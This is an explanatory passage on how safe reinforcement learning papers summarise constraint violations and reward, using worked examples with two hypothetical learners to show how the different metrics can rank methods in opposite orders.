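Once researchers define a violation, they can record a constraint cost for each episode of a training run. To compare methods, they have to summarize each run's costs, usually as a single number, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two runs in opposite orders.

Two hypothetical learners, A and B, each train for a million steps, in 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, under a cost limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Their training consists of ten blocks of 100 episodes, and each learner's cost is the same in every episode of a block.

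| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Learner B | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Learner A starts badly and improves until it meets the limit. Learner B alternates between heavy violation and perfect safety before it settles. In the formulas, $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$, $K$ is the number of episodes, $N$ is the number of steps in the whole run and $d$ is the cost limit.

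### The cost of the final policy

The simplest summary ignores the list and tests the policy that comes out at the end:

$$J_c(\pi_K) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} C_m ,$$

where the sum runs over $M$ test episodes. Both learners score 25 and both pass, because the measure leaves out everything that happened during training.

Ray and colleagues report a version that subtracts the limit, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the same excess for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learner that ignores cost:

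$$\frac{\max(0,\; J_c(\pi_K) - d)}{J_c(\pi_{\text{PPO}}) - d} .$$

A score of 0 means that the final policy is within the limit, and a score of 1 means that it is as far over as PPO. Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym tasks that have costs, the Lagrangian version of PPO scored 0.026 and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, a closely related learner, scored 0.018, so both had almost reached the limit by the end of training. Over all of training, though, they incurred costs at 0.245 and 0.265 times PPO's rate, respectively. Some of that cost was permitted, since a policy exactly on the limit still takes unsafe steps. The order of the two methods also reverses between the measures, but the gaps are small and there were only three runs per task, so I wouldn't read much into the reversal.

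### Totals and rates

Most papers on recovery methods, *Recovery RL* included, plot cumulative violations. If the unit is the unsafe step, the running total after $n$ steps is

$$V(n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t .$$

The curve never falls, so safe behaviour later can't offset earlier violations. Its slope is the current frequency of violations, and a flat stretch means the agent has stopped violating constraints. By the end of training, A has taken 43,000 unsafe steps and B has taken 37,000.

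The total takes no account of the limit, and it grows with the length of the run, so it can't fairly compare a method that trained for one million steps with another that trained for ten. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend the cost rate:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t .$$

A's cost rate is 0.043 and B's is 0.037. Some earlier researchers had compared cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, a method that depends heavily on judgment. Others had counted how often an agent entered an undesired state. Ray's group endorses such counts and argues that dividing by the number of steps makes the result more intuitive and allows comparison between runs of unequal length. They also like the simple check this allows. If $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length, the average training episode met the limit when $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$. This product is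 43 for A and 37 for B, so both fail the check.

The division can hide early violations. Suppose that A had settled at a cost of 20 after its fourth block, instead of 25, and had kept training. Its average cost would have fallen with every further block and reached exactly 25 after 40 blocks. The run would then pass the check despite its early violations. Ray's group concedes that a much longer run can "average away" a bad start, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, even though the steady one is clearly preferable.

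There is a deeper disagreement about which costs should count. Ray and colleagues include all of them, even those within the limit, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. But in the same paper they defend constraints by arguing that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. These views are hard to reconcile. If 25 unsafe steps per episode are acceptable, an agent that takes 10 is no safer in any useful sense than one that takes 25, yet its cost rate is less than half as high.

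The cost rate includes cost incurred under the limit, which matters for methods that deliberately stay below it. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start training with a strict limit and loosen it as learning proceeds, because they had noticed that lower limits usually cause smaller bursts of cost. On Safety Gym tasks they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over five runs per task, their method had a lower cost rate than the same learner without the schedule, at similar return. Part of that gain may come from smaller bursts above 25, and part from early episodes with a cost of 10 when 25 was allowed. The cost rate doesn't separate the two, which is a problem if any cost under the limit is acceptable, but not if every unsafe step does harm.

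### Signed and positive excess

To bring the limit into the sum, subtract it from each episode's cost. The mean signed excess is

$$E_{\text{signed}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d) .$$

This measure is 18 for A and 12 for B. Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, so each of B's blocks at cost 0 contributes −25, which offsets nearly half of the overshoot of 55 in the block before it. When all episodes have the same length, the measure equals $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} - d$ and ranks methods in the same order as the cost rate. The only information it adds is whether a run met the limit on average, which a negative score indicates.

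The mean positive excess removes the credit:

$$E_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; C_k - d) .$$

Now A scores 18 and B scores 22, which reverses the ranking. The positive excess equals the signed excess plus the average unused allowance. Learner A never drops below 25, so it scores 18 on both measures. Learner B leaves 25 unused in four of ten blocks, an average of 10 per block, which raises its score from 12 to 22.

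Positive excess leaves out every cost within the limit. It also counts one episode that overshoots by 100 the same as a hundred episodes that overshoot by 1, which would be a poor way to judge car crashes.

The score also depends on how often researchers measure cost. Suppose that someone records only the average cost over each pair of blocks. B's 80 and 0 become a steady 40, and its mean positive excess drops from 22 to 12, while A's stays at 18. A scores worse than B again, because averaging before taking the positive part lets costs below the limit offset costs above it. Testing the policy only at intervals can distort the score as well, since B scores 44 if tested only in odd-numbered blocks and 0 if tested only in even-numbered ones. A paper that reports overshoot should therefore state the interval between measurements and the number of episodes used for each.

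When the designer tolerates no unsafe steps, the cost limit is 0, and signed and positive excess are equal because an episode's cost can't be negative. Many recovery methods are closer to this case than to a limit of 25, so for them the choice between signed and positive excess matters less than the choice between a total and a rate.

### Weak and strong violation in theory

Theorists meet the same choice when they try to prove that an algorithm violates constraints only a little while it learns. Their basic quantity is regret, the reward that the learner loses, summed over episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. They sum violations in the same way:

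$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) .$$

Unlike strong violation, weak violation lets safe policies cancel unsafe ones. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) trace strong violation to Efroni et al. (2020) and defend it with cases where harm does not average out. In power grids, repeated violations add up to mechanical and thermal stress. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage.

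The theorems bound how fast the sum can grow with the number of episodes $K$. A bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ allows the sum to grow tenfold when training lasts a hundred times longer, so the average violation per episode shrinks. A bound of order 1 means the sum stays below a constant however long training lasts. The notation $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and the constants can be large.

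A low weak violation is comparatively easy to prove. The algorithm aims below the limit by a small safety margin, and the sum of the margins over all episodes offsets the sum of the errors. The policy can keep swinging above and below the limit, as B does. This argument fails for strong violation, because the margin in a safe episode can't offset an error in another episode.

FlexDOME, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues propose, covers the errors episode by episode. It works in this order:

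1. From the data so far, it estimates the rewards, the constraint signal and the transition probabilities.
2. It evaluates the current policy against a constraint tightened by a margin, which is large at first and shrinks as the estimates improve.
3. It updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier by one step each. Two extra terms, one that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme and one that holds the multiplier down, damp the swings that would otherwise break through the margin.
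4. It runs the new policy for an episode and adds the outcome to the data.

The proof needs the margin to shrink no faster than the errors do. Under that condition the strong violation is $\tilde{O}(1)$, nearly constant however long training lasts. But the strong reward regret is $\tilde{O}(K^{5/6})$, so with 64 times as many episodes, the bound on lost reward grows 32-fold. Three earlier algorithms in the paper's comparison have bounds of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$ for both quantities. Their bound on lost reward would grow only eightfold, but their bound on violation also grows with training. Their convergence guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies used in training, not the last one.

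Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, keep the strong violation, which they call constraint regret, at exactly zero with high probability. This requires a further assumption, that the algorithm is given a baseline policy known to be safe, along with its expected cost. The algorithm runs only this baseline until it has enough data, then chooses policies using costs inflated by its uncertainty, which gives poorly explored actions higher costs. The opening phase is longer when the baseline's cost is closer to the limit, and halving this gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes in the bound. In simulations over 20 runs, the constraint regret stayed at zero, while an earlier algorithm without the inflated costs accumulated a large amount.

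These results differ from the experiments on recovery methods in two ways. The proofs cover problems with a finite set of states, small enough to count visits to each, whereas recovery methods mostly use neural networks on continuous states. The sums also use $J_c(\pi_k)$, the *expected* cost of each policy, rather than the costs of actual episodes. If a policy costs 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half, its expected cost is 25, which equals the limit, so it adds nothing to the strong violation. But half of its episodes exceed the limit by 25, so the mean positive excess per episode is 12.5. An experimenter who computes the positive excess from single episodes will, on average, get a figure at least as high as the one the theorem bounds.

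### CumViol and overshoot in practice

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks that run on graphics processors, apply the positive-excess idea to training curves. If $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episode cost measured after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, then

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt .$$

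The integral adds up the overshoot over training. Dividing it by the length of training gives the average overshoot, and dividing again by the limit gives that average as a fraction of the limit. A score of 0 means the method never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means its average overshoot was half the limit. Learner A scores 18/25, or 0.72, and learner B scores 22/25, or 0.88.

Because CumViol is divided by the number of blocks, it doesn't measure total harm. If A trained for ten more blocks at a cost of 25, its CumViol would halve to 0.36, though the harm would be the same. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every method 500 million steps. Dividing by the limit makes tasks comparable, but it inflates the score when the limit is small. An average overshoot of 18 gives 0.72 with a limit of 25 and 18 with a limit of 1. The measure is undefined with a limit of 0, which is a problem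 because recovery methods are most promising on those tasks. The costs also come from evaluation rollouts, so CumViol doesn't count the unsafe steps in the training run itself.

The group computed CumViol for four constrained methods, none of them recovery methods, on the easiest level of each of eight tasks, averaging over ten runs. PPOLag is the Lagrangian version of PPO, and PPOPID updates the Lagrange multiplier differently. P3O raises a penalty on cost while the constraint is violated, and FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy while bounding the expected cost.

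The clearest result comes from Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated human figure runs forward and incurs a cost for every step above a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit at the end of training, so a table of final policies would have shown them all as safe. During training, however, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

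FOCOPS's low overshoot probably reflects its lack of progress more than careful exploration. It barely learned on this task, and a figure that hardly runs has little opportunity to exceed the speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues also report a measure of how early each method earns its reward, which guards against mistaking a failure to learn for careful exploration.

PPOPID overshot less than PPOLag on every task where either overshot, because its multiplier raises and lowers the penalty sooner. PPOLag's multiplier responds only to accumulated excess and so lags behind the cost, while PPOPID's also responds to the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing. The two methods were close at the end of training, so most of the improvement would not show in a comparison of final policies.

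P3O had the highest overshoot on every task with violations except Point Circle. No method ever exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, but even PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the limit on those tasks, so a score of zero there is not evidence of safe learning. On Point Push and Point Circle, every method overshot noticeably. Tomilin's group explains that the agent has to find out which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. Recovery methods use offline data to shorten that stage, and these two tasks would be well suited to testing whether that works.

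### One name for several quantities

Papers in this literature name their measures inconsistently. Ray and colleagues describe the cost rate as a measure of "safety regret". Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, call it "Cost Regret", define it as total cost divided by total steps, and then plot it as a share of PPO's value. Bura and colleagues use "constraint regret" for the sum of positive excess, which can rank two methods in the opposite order from the cost rate. Tomilin and colleagues use "cumulative violation" for an average, while *Recovery RL* uses "cumulative" for a running total.

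| Summary | Other names | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-policy cost | cost return | 25 | 25 |
| Total unsafe steps | cumulative violations, total cost | 43,000 | 37,000 |
| Cost rate | safety regret, cost regret | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Mean signed excess | weak violation, when summed | 18 | 12 |
| Mean positive excess | strong violation or constraint regret, when summed | 18 | 22 |
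| Normalised overshoot | CumViol, cumulative violation | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The confusion can change what a result seems to show. Zhan and colleagues report that their method, which learns from camera images, had lower cost regret than two other methods on five of six Safety Gym tasks. This means it took fewer unsafe steps overall, but a reader who knows "regret" from the theory papers would conclude that it exceeded a limit by less. Counting every unsafe step is right for their purpose because they want violations to approach zero, not just stay under an allowance.

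### The longest unsafe run

None of these summaries depends on the order of steps inside an episode. The expected maximum consecutive cost steps of Eckel and colleagues, or EMCC for short, does. If $\ell_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$, $T_\tau$ the episode's length and $D$ a batch of episodes between two policy updates, then

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{\ell_\tau}{T_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big] .$$

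For each third of training, the published tables report an average over only the worst tenth of the batches. A value of 0.83 therefore means that in those batches, the longest unsafe run took up 83 percent of its episode on average.

The costs of learners A and B do not determine their EMCC, which depends on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. If no two of the 100 unsafe steps in each of A's first episodes were consecutive, the longest run would be one step, or 0.001 of an episode. If B's 80 were all consecutive, the longest run would be 80 steps, or 0.08 of an episode.

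Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms with three independent training runs (seeds) each, which is few for a measure based on extremes. On a task where a simple robot earns reward by circling and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary, two Lagrangian methods ranked in opposite orders under EMCC and the cost rate. One builds on TRPO and the other on SAC, an off-policy algorithm.

| Point Circle, cost limit 25 | TRPO with Lagrangian | SAC with Lagrangian |
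|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Cost of the final policy | 74.7 | 182.4 |

The SAC method was about twice as unsafe by cost rate but safer by EMCC in every third of training. A plausible explanation is that the SAC agent repeatedly crossed the boundary and returned as it circled, so it spent a lot of time outside but never stayed there for long.

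I doubt that the SAC method's lower EMCC means it explores more safely. A third of its steps were unsafe, and its final cost was seven times the limit. EMCC also rises with batch size even when the agents behave identically, and on this task the TRPO method collected 20 episodes between updates while the SAC method collected one.

The hardest of the group's small navigation tasks gives stronger evidence for the measure. There CPO, an on-policy method that enforces the constraint at each update, and WCSAC, a risk-averse variant of SAC, had the same cost rate, 0.11. CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 to 0.31 to 0.20 over the three thirds, while WCSAC's stayed between 0.50 and 0.57. CPO's EMCC was lower even though the batch effect worked against it, since it collected ten episodes per update and WCSAC collected one. The agents differed in how long they stayed in the forbidden area, which the cost rate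 did not reflect. However, WCSAC's final policy had a cost near 0, while CPO's averaged 8.3, above the task's limit of 5.

Eckel's group points out a further weakness of EMCC, which is that it can be low even when the agent has converged on an unsafe route. On three of the small tasks, the Lagrangian version of TRPO learned to drive straight across the forbidden area and stopped exploring. The crossing took about 9 steps of a 50-step episode, and the EMCC settled at about 0.2, among the lowest scores in the comparison. The group recommends reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which in this case stayed above the limit.

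### Matching the summary to the harm

If a violation does irreversible harm, later behaviour should never reduce the summary, because a broken gripper stays broken however many safe episodes follow. This rules out signed excess, and also division by training length unless every run is equally long. The undivided total is the natural choice, counted in whichever unit matches the damage. If harm begins only above a threshold, as with heat in a power line, the sum of positive excess is better than the total, and A then has the better record. If harm grows with the length of exposure, the longest unsafe stretch should be reported with the total. The worst single episode is also worth reporting, and B does better on it, with 80 against A's 100.

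Some constraints set a budget that the agent may spend. Bura and colleagues mention limits on the power that a wireless device radiates, partly to preserve its battery, and on how often a self-driving car brakes, for the comfort of its passengers. If the unused allowance carries over, as charge left in a battery does, signed excess is the correct measure, and B's idle blocks do offset its high-cost ones. If the allowance expires at the end of each episode, positive excess is correct. The cost rate fits cases where every unsafe step does about the same small harm and its timing doesn't matter.

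In the *Recovery RL* tasks, violations are irreversible, since each one ends the episode and could require a repair. The paper plots the running total of episodes with a violation, which is the right summary for such tasks if the methods train for the same number of episodes and the plot shows the whole curve.

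## Reporting violations and return together

An agent that never moves commits no violations, and an agent that ignores safety usually earns the most reward, so neither violations nor return is very informative alone. Tomilin and colleagues report both extremes in CRAX, on the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk forward while keeping four feet off the ground. PPO, which ignores cost, earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9 per episode. Its Lagrangian version reduced the cost to 1.4, far below the limit of 25, but earned a reward of 0.0. Ranking the agents by cost alone would put the Lagrangian agent well ahead, although it had learned nothing useful.

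The unconstrained learner doesn't always get the highest return, because crashes that end an episode also cut its practice short. In the Object Extraction task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, Recovery RL with a planning recovery policy had the most successes and the fewest violations, so any reporting format would rank it first. The format matters when a method does better on one number and worse on the other.

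### Two curves side by side

Ray and colleagues plot average episode return and average episode cost against training steps in neighbouring panels. A dashed line marks the cost limit, and another panel shows the cost rate. Readers can see when a learner starts to earn reward and whether its cost rises at the same time.

Reporting violations and return together prevents some bad conclusions. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) plots episode reward above the running total of violations for four simulated robots. The CPQ baseline had the fewest violations, but its rewards were too low to count as learning the task. The paper's proposed method had about as many violations as the next safest baseline on three of the four robots, and earned more reward.

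Averaging over runs can make such a figure misleading. Suppose one run of a method ends with a return of 100 and a cost of 50, and another ends with a return of 0 and a cost of 0. The averages are a return of 50 and a cost of 25, which looks like a decent policy exactly at a limit of 25, even though one run had twice the allowed cost and the other learned nothing. Plotting each run as a thin line, in the same style in both panels, would reveal this.

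Some papers summarize the curves in a table. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the average return over the last 100 training steps, followed in parentheses by the percentage of policies during training that met the constraint. This percentage is an improvement on testing the final policy because it covers the whole run, but it ignores the size of each violation. Learners A and B from the previous section both score 60 percent, although A's mean overshoot was 18 and B's was 22.

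Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot cumulative successes beside cumulative violations, both counted in episodes. To count successes, they define a set of goal states for each task. The two counts are easy to interpret together because every episode ends in a success, a violation or neither, and a large share of episodes with neither suggests an overly cautious agent. However, a success count doesn't distinguish quick successes from slow ones.

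From these plots, the group observes that no other method was both safer and more successful than Recovery RL in any simulated task. This is a weaker result than beating every competitor on both measures, which Recovery RL did on Object Extraction. With the moving obstacle added to that task, it had fewer successes than the next best method, and a reader has to decide whether the avoided violations justify the lost successes.

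### Return against violations

Thomas and colleagues plot return against cumulative violations, so each curve shows the return a learner had reached after a given number of violations. Their ordinary model-based baseline learned in about as few steps as their safe method but violated the constraint more often, so the difference between the two is clearer in this plot than in a plot of return against steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) uses the same axes for four simulated robots. Its method and that of Thomas's group reached high returns after few violations, while two Lagrangian methods had much lower returns even after many.

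These axes leave out time. A learner that takes ten times as many steps to reach the same return looks equally good if it commits no more violations on the way. The curves also end at different violation counts. If one method finishes training with 30 violations and another with 500, their curves can be compared only over the first 30, when the second method has barely started training. Once an agent stops violating constraints, all its later progress appears as a vertical line.

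A related plot has one point per setting. Most safe learning methods have some adjustable degree of caution, so a single result reflects the chosen setting as much as the method. Suppose that method X ends with 150 successes and 10 violations, and method Y with 180 successes and 30 violations, so that neither is clearly better. A stricter setting of Y might give 160 successes and 8 violations, which beats X on both counts, or only 90 successes and 8 violations, which leaves X the better choice for someone who can tolerate at most ten violations. A method's frontier consists of the settings that none of its other settings beats on both counts, and comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing two arbitrary points.

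Several papers contain the data for such a plot. Thomas and colleagues raised the fixed cost their method assigns to ending in an unsafe state, which substantially reduced violations but slowed learning. *SAFER* (2022), whose method learns reusable skills before the main task, reports the final success rate and the violations for a range of safety bounds on one of its tasks. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian version of PPO with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained, so a method that looks weak at one limit may look competitive at another.

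Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted final successes and violations on Object Extraction for many settings, averaged over ten runs each. The results of the reward penalty and Lagrangian baselines depended heavily on the penalty weight. Recovery RL kept violations fairly low across a range of risk thresholds, provided that the risk discount stayed fixed. That insensitivity may matter more than the best result to a user who can't run a long search on a physical robot. The plot doesn't show when the violations happened, and it requires a lot of training, since six settings with ten runs each take 60 runs per method.

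### Safety Gym's rule and its normalised scores

Ray and colleagues avoid choosing an exchange rate between return and cost. They first separate agents by whether the final policy satisfies the constraint, and every agent that fails is strictly worse than every agent that passes. Among agents that pass and have trained for the same number of steps, $A_1$ dominates $A_2$ if

$$J_r(A_1) \ge J_r(A_2) \;\text{ and }\; \rho_c(A_1) < \rho_c(A_2), \qquad\text{or}\qquad J_r(A_1) > J_r(A_2) \;\text{ and }\; \rho_c(A_1) \le \rho_c(A_2),$$

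where $J_r$ is the final return and $\rho_c$ the cost rate over all of training. In words, it must be better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The group presents this as a common rule for its own discussion and says that other situations call for other rules.

To compare algorithms over many tasks, they divide each algorithm's return and cost rate by PPO's values on the same task, then average the results over tasks and seeds. They normalise the excess of the final cost over the limit in a similar way, described in the previous section. An algorithm passes if its average excess is zero or within noise of zero. One algorithm dominates another if both pass and it has a higher normalised return and a lower normalised cost rate.

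| Tasks | Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | PPO with Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| | TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| | CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| 6 with the Point robot | PPO with Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.278 |
| | TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.274 |
| | CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.514 |
| 6 with the Doggo robot | PPO with Lagrangian | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
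| | TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

If we treat the small amounts by which the Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit as noise, the TRPO version dominates the PPO version on the Point tasks, with a much higher return and a slightly lower cost rate. Over all 18 tasks neither dominates, since the TRPO version had a higher return and the PPO version had a lower cost rate. CPO ranks below both in each comparison, despite its much higher return, because its final cost was well over the limit.

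A rule like this cannot eliminate an idle agent with zero cost unless a competitor also has zero cost. On the Doggo tasks, where a four-legged robot must first learn to walk, the PPO version earned a normalised return of 0.0, but the TRPO version does not dominate it because the PPO version had a lower cost rate. The average return over all 18 tasks also hides this failure, since 0.24 is the mean of 0.348 on Point, 0.373 on the wheeled Car robot and 0.000 on Doggo.

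A pass/fail threshold also magnifies small differences. Tomilin and colleagues award a "win" on each task to the method with the highest reward among those with a final cost below 25. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and the Lagrangian version of PPO had a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, so PPO won despite its lower reward. Both would count as safe under Ray's allowance for noise. On the hardest Spider Lift level, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because every method with a higher reward exceeded the limit. A table of wins should therefore include the rewards.

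*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a successor to Safety Gym, divides the cost by the limit instead of by PPO's cost. A value of 1.00 is therefore the limit, and reducing the cost counts as an improvement only above that value. The table shows results over the limit in grey, compliant results in black and the highest compliant reward in green. This is easier to read than a score relative to PPO, but it treats policies at 0.2 and 0.9 as equally safe, which is appropriate when the limit is a budget but not when every unsafe step does harm.

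### The success-to-violation ratio

Thananjeyan and colleagues wanted a single number and chose

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{cumulative successes} + 1}{\text{cumulative violations} + 1}.$$

Adding 1 avoids division by zero. They plot the ratio after every episode and tuned all the methods to maximise it. It is also the basis for their claim that Recovery RL trades violations for successes 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best method in simulation.

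The ratio can favour a learner that rarely completes the task. One with 200 successes and 9 violations scores 201/10, or 20.1, while one with 20 successes and no violations scores 21/1, or 21. This happens because the 1 added to the denominator makes the earliest violations lower the score far more than later ones. Going from 0 violations to 1 halves the score, while going from 9 to 10 lowers it by about 9 percent. These drops produce the sawtooth shape of the published curves.

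An agent that does nothing scores 1, which is higher than the 0.67 scored by an unconstrained learner with 100 successes and 150 violations.

Averaging over seeds makes the problem worse. If two seeds have 200 successes each, but one has 0 violations and the other has 19, their ratios are 201 and 10.05, and the mean is 105.5. Averaging the counts first gives 200 successes and 9.5 violations, for a ratio of 19.1. The larger figure comes almost entirely from the clean run, and a single violation in that run would cut it to 55.3. The published ratio curves average ten runs, and a paper that reports such an average should say how it was calculated. The geometric mean, 44.9 here, is less sensitive to one lucky seed, but it should still be reported with the counts.

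The ratio also depends on when training stops. Suppose every episode ends in either success or a constraint violation. Method A has 4 violations in its first 50 episodes and none afterwards, and method B has one in every 50 episodes forever.

| Episodes | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97/5 = 19.4 | 99/3 = 33.0 |
| 200 | 197/5 = 39.4 | 197/5 = 39.4 |
| 1,000 | 997/5 = 199.4 | 981/21 = 46.7 |

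A is worse at 100 episodes, equal at 200 and more than four times better at 1,000. The later advantage is real because A has stopped crashing, but "four times better" is meaningful only if the length of the run is stated.

Other papers build ratios from return instead of successes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* divides return by violations, after scaling by the largest return of any trajectory. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports reward-to-cost ratios for a later recovery method. Adding auxiliary rewards to the task policy's training reduced reward somewhat and violations significantly, which raised the ratio.

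Ratios of return to violations need positive returns, but returns in the Recovery RL navigation tasks are negative. An agent with a return of −20 and 5 violations would score −4, while one with the same return and 10 violations would score higher, at −2. Even with positive returns, adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the order of two ratios, although it leaves the problem much the same when episodes have a fixed length. The Recovery RL ratio counts successes instead, so it is better than the return-based ratios in this respect.

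Much of the original evidence still holds because the paper also reports successes and violations separately. Thananjeyan and colleagues explain that the baselines often had low ratios because they completed the task about as often as Recovery RL but with many more violations. Readers can use the plots of the counts to check that Recovery RL's high ratio did not come from an overly cautious agent.

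### Episodes missing from the plot

Recovery RL's reward curves leave out every episode with a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues say they did this because including those episodes would bias the curves against methods that violate constraints often. The curves therefore estimate $\mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid \text{no violation}]$, and each method's average covers a different set of episodes.

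Excluding crashed episodes from the return can make a reckless agent look like a better learner than a careful one. Suppose a robot starts half its episodes from an easy position, where a good run returns −10, and the other half from a hard one, where a good run returns −30. A careful agent succeeds from both and averages −20. A reckless agent succeeds from the easy position but always crashes from the hard one, so its average is −10 once the crashed episodes are excluded.

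Something similar could happen on the group's physical robot, which had two starting positions. The unconstrained agent never made progress from the harder one and is missing from the reward plot. Some of the other curves show a single run because only one run in three was free of violations. In the simulated tasks, the curves have gaps where a method's episodes contained violations, so neighbouring points may be based on very different amounts of data.

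The stated reason also fits poorly with the block-lifting rewards, under which an early violation can get a higher return than a slow success. Including the failures could have made the clumsy agents look better rather than worse. Return is a bad measure when a violation ends an episode early, and the success rate over *all* episodes is better.

Averaging return over only the safe episodes probably works against Recovery RL. The average includes its slow episodes, where the recovery policy intervened and the robot wasted time, as long as they were safe, but leaves out the baselines' crashes. Recovery RL still reached better solutions sooner than the baselines in every simulated task except the one with the moving obstacle. I would trust that finding more if the plots showed the percentage of episodes included in each curve.

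The *Case Study* of OmniSafe, a software library of safe learning algorithms, removes data on the cost side, where this does more harm. It plots the distribution of episode rewards and costs over 10 million training steps, with five seeds per method, after discarding points more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then evaluates the methods by their largest violation, labeled "Extremes", and by how often the cost stays below the limit.

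In a hypothetical run of 1,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25, 990 episodes have a cost of 20 and 10 have a cost of 500. The mean is 24.8 and the standard deviation is about 47.8, so the filter removes everything more than three standard deviations above the mean, or about 168, including all ten violations. The plot then shows a maximum of 20, with every episode under the limit.

The filter can do this however bad the disasters are. If a fraction $p$ of episodes costs $D$ more than the rest, the bad episodes lie $(1-p)D$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The filter removes them when

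$$(1-p)D > 3D\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \quad\text{that is, when } p < 0.1 .$$

$D$ cancels, so outlier removal drops a disaster of any size if it happens in fewer than one episode in ten, and keeps it otherwise. Real cost distributions are messier, and the result also depends on whether the standard deviation comes from one method's episodes or from all methods pooled. Dropping outliers makes sense if a faulty sensor produced them. In a simulator, though, a cost of 500 results from the agent's own actions, and rare severe episodes are the most important ones to find in a safety evaluation.

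OmniSafe and CRAX report different results for P3O. OmniSafe's case study describes it as conservative, with slightly lower rewards and steadier costs than the Lagrangian version of PPO, while in CRAX it overshot the limit more than the Lagrangian version on most tasks. The tasks, settings and training length all differ, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The filter might also contribute, but nobody can tell without the discarded points.

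### How early the reward arrives

Tomilin and colleagues pair their overshoot measure, CumViol, with a measure of how soon a method earns its reward. They average the episode return over the whole of training and divide by a reference value:

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{\text{average return over training}}{R_{\text{best}}} ,$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest final return among the compared methods on that task, and the final return is the mean over the last tenth of the curve. Suppose that two methods both climb in a straight line from 0 to the best final return and stay there. One that arrives after a tenth of training scores 0.95, and one that arrives after nine tenths scores 0.55.

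The group leaves unconstrained PPO out of $R_{\text{best}}$ because its high returns would push all the other scores towards zero on tasks where safety greatly reduces return. The scores therefore depend on which methods are compared, and adding a stronger one lowers the other methods' scores.

P3O had the highest mean efficiency on the easiest levels, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the Lagrangian version of PPO and 0.48 for PPOPID. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. But it also overshot the cost limit most on every task with violations except Point Circle, as the previous section showed.

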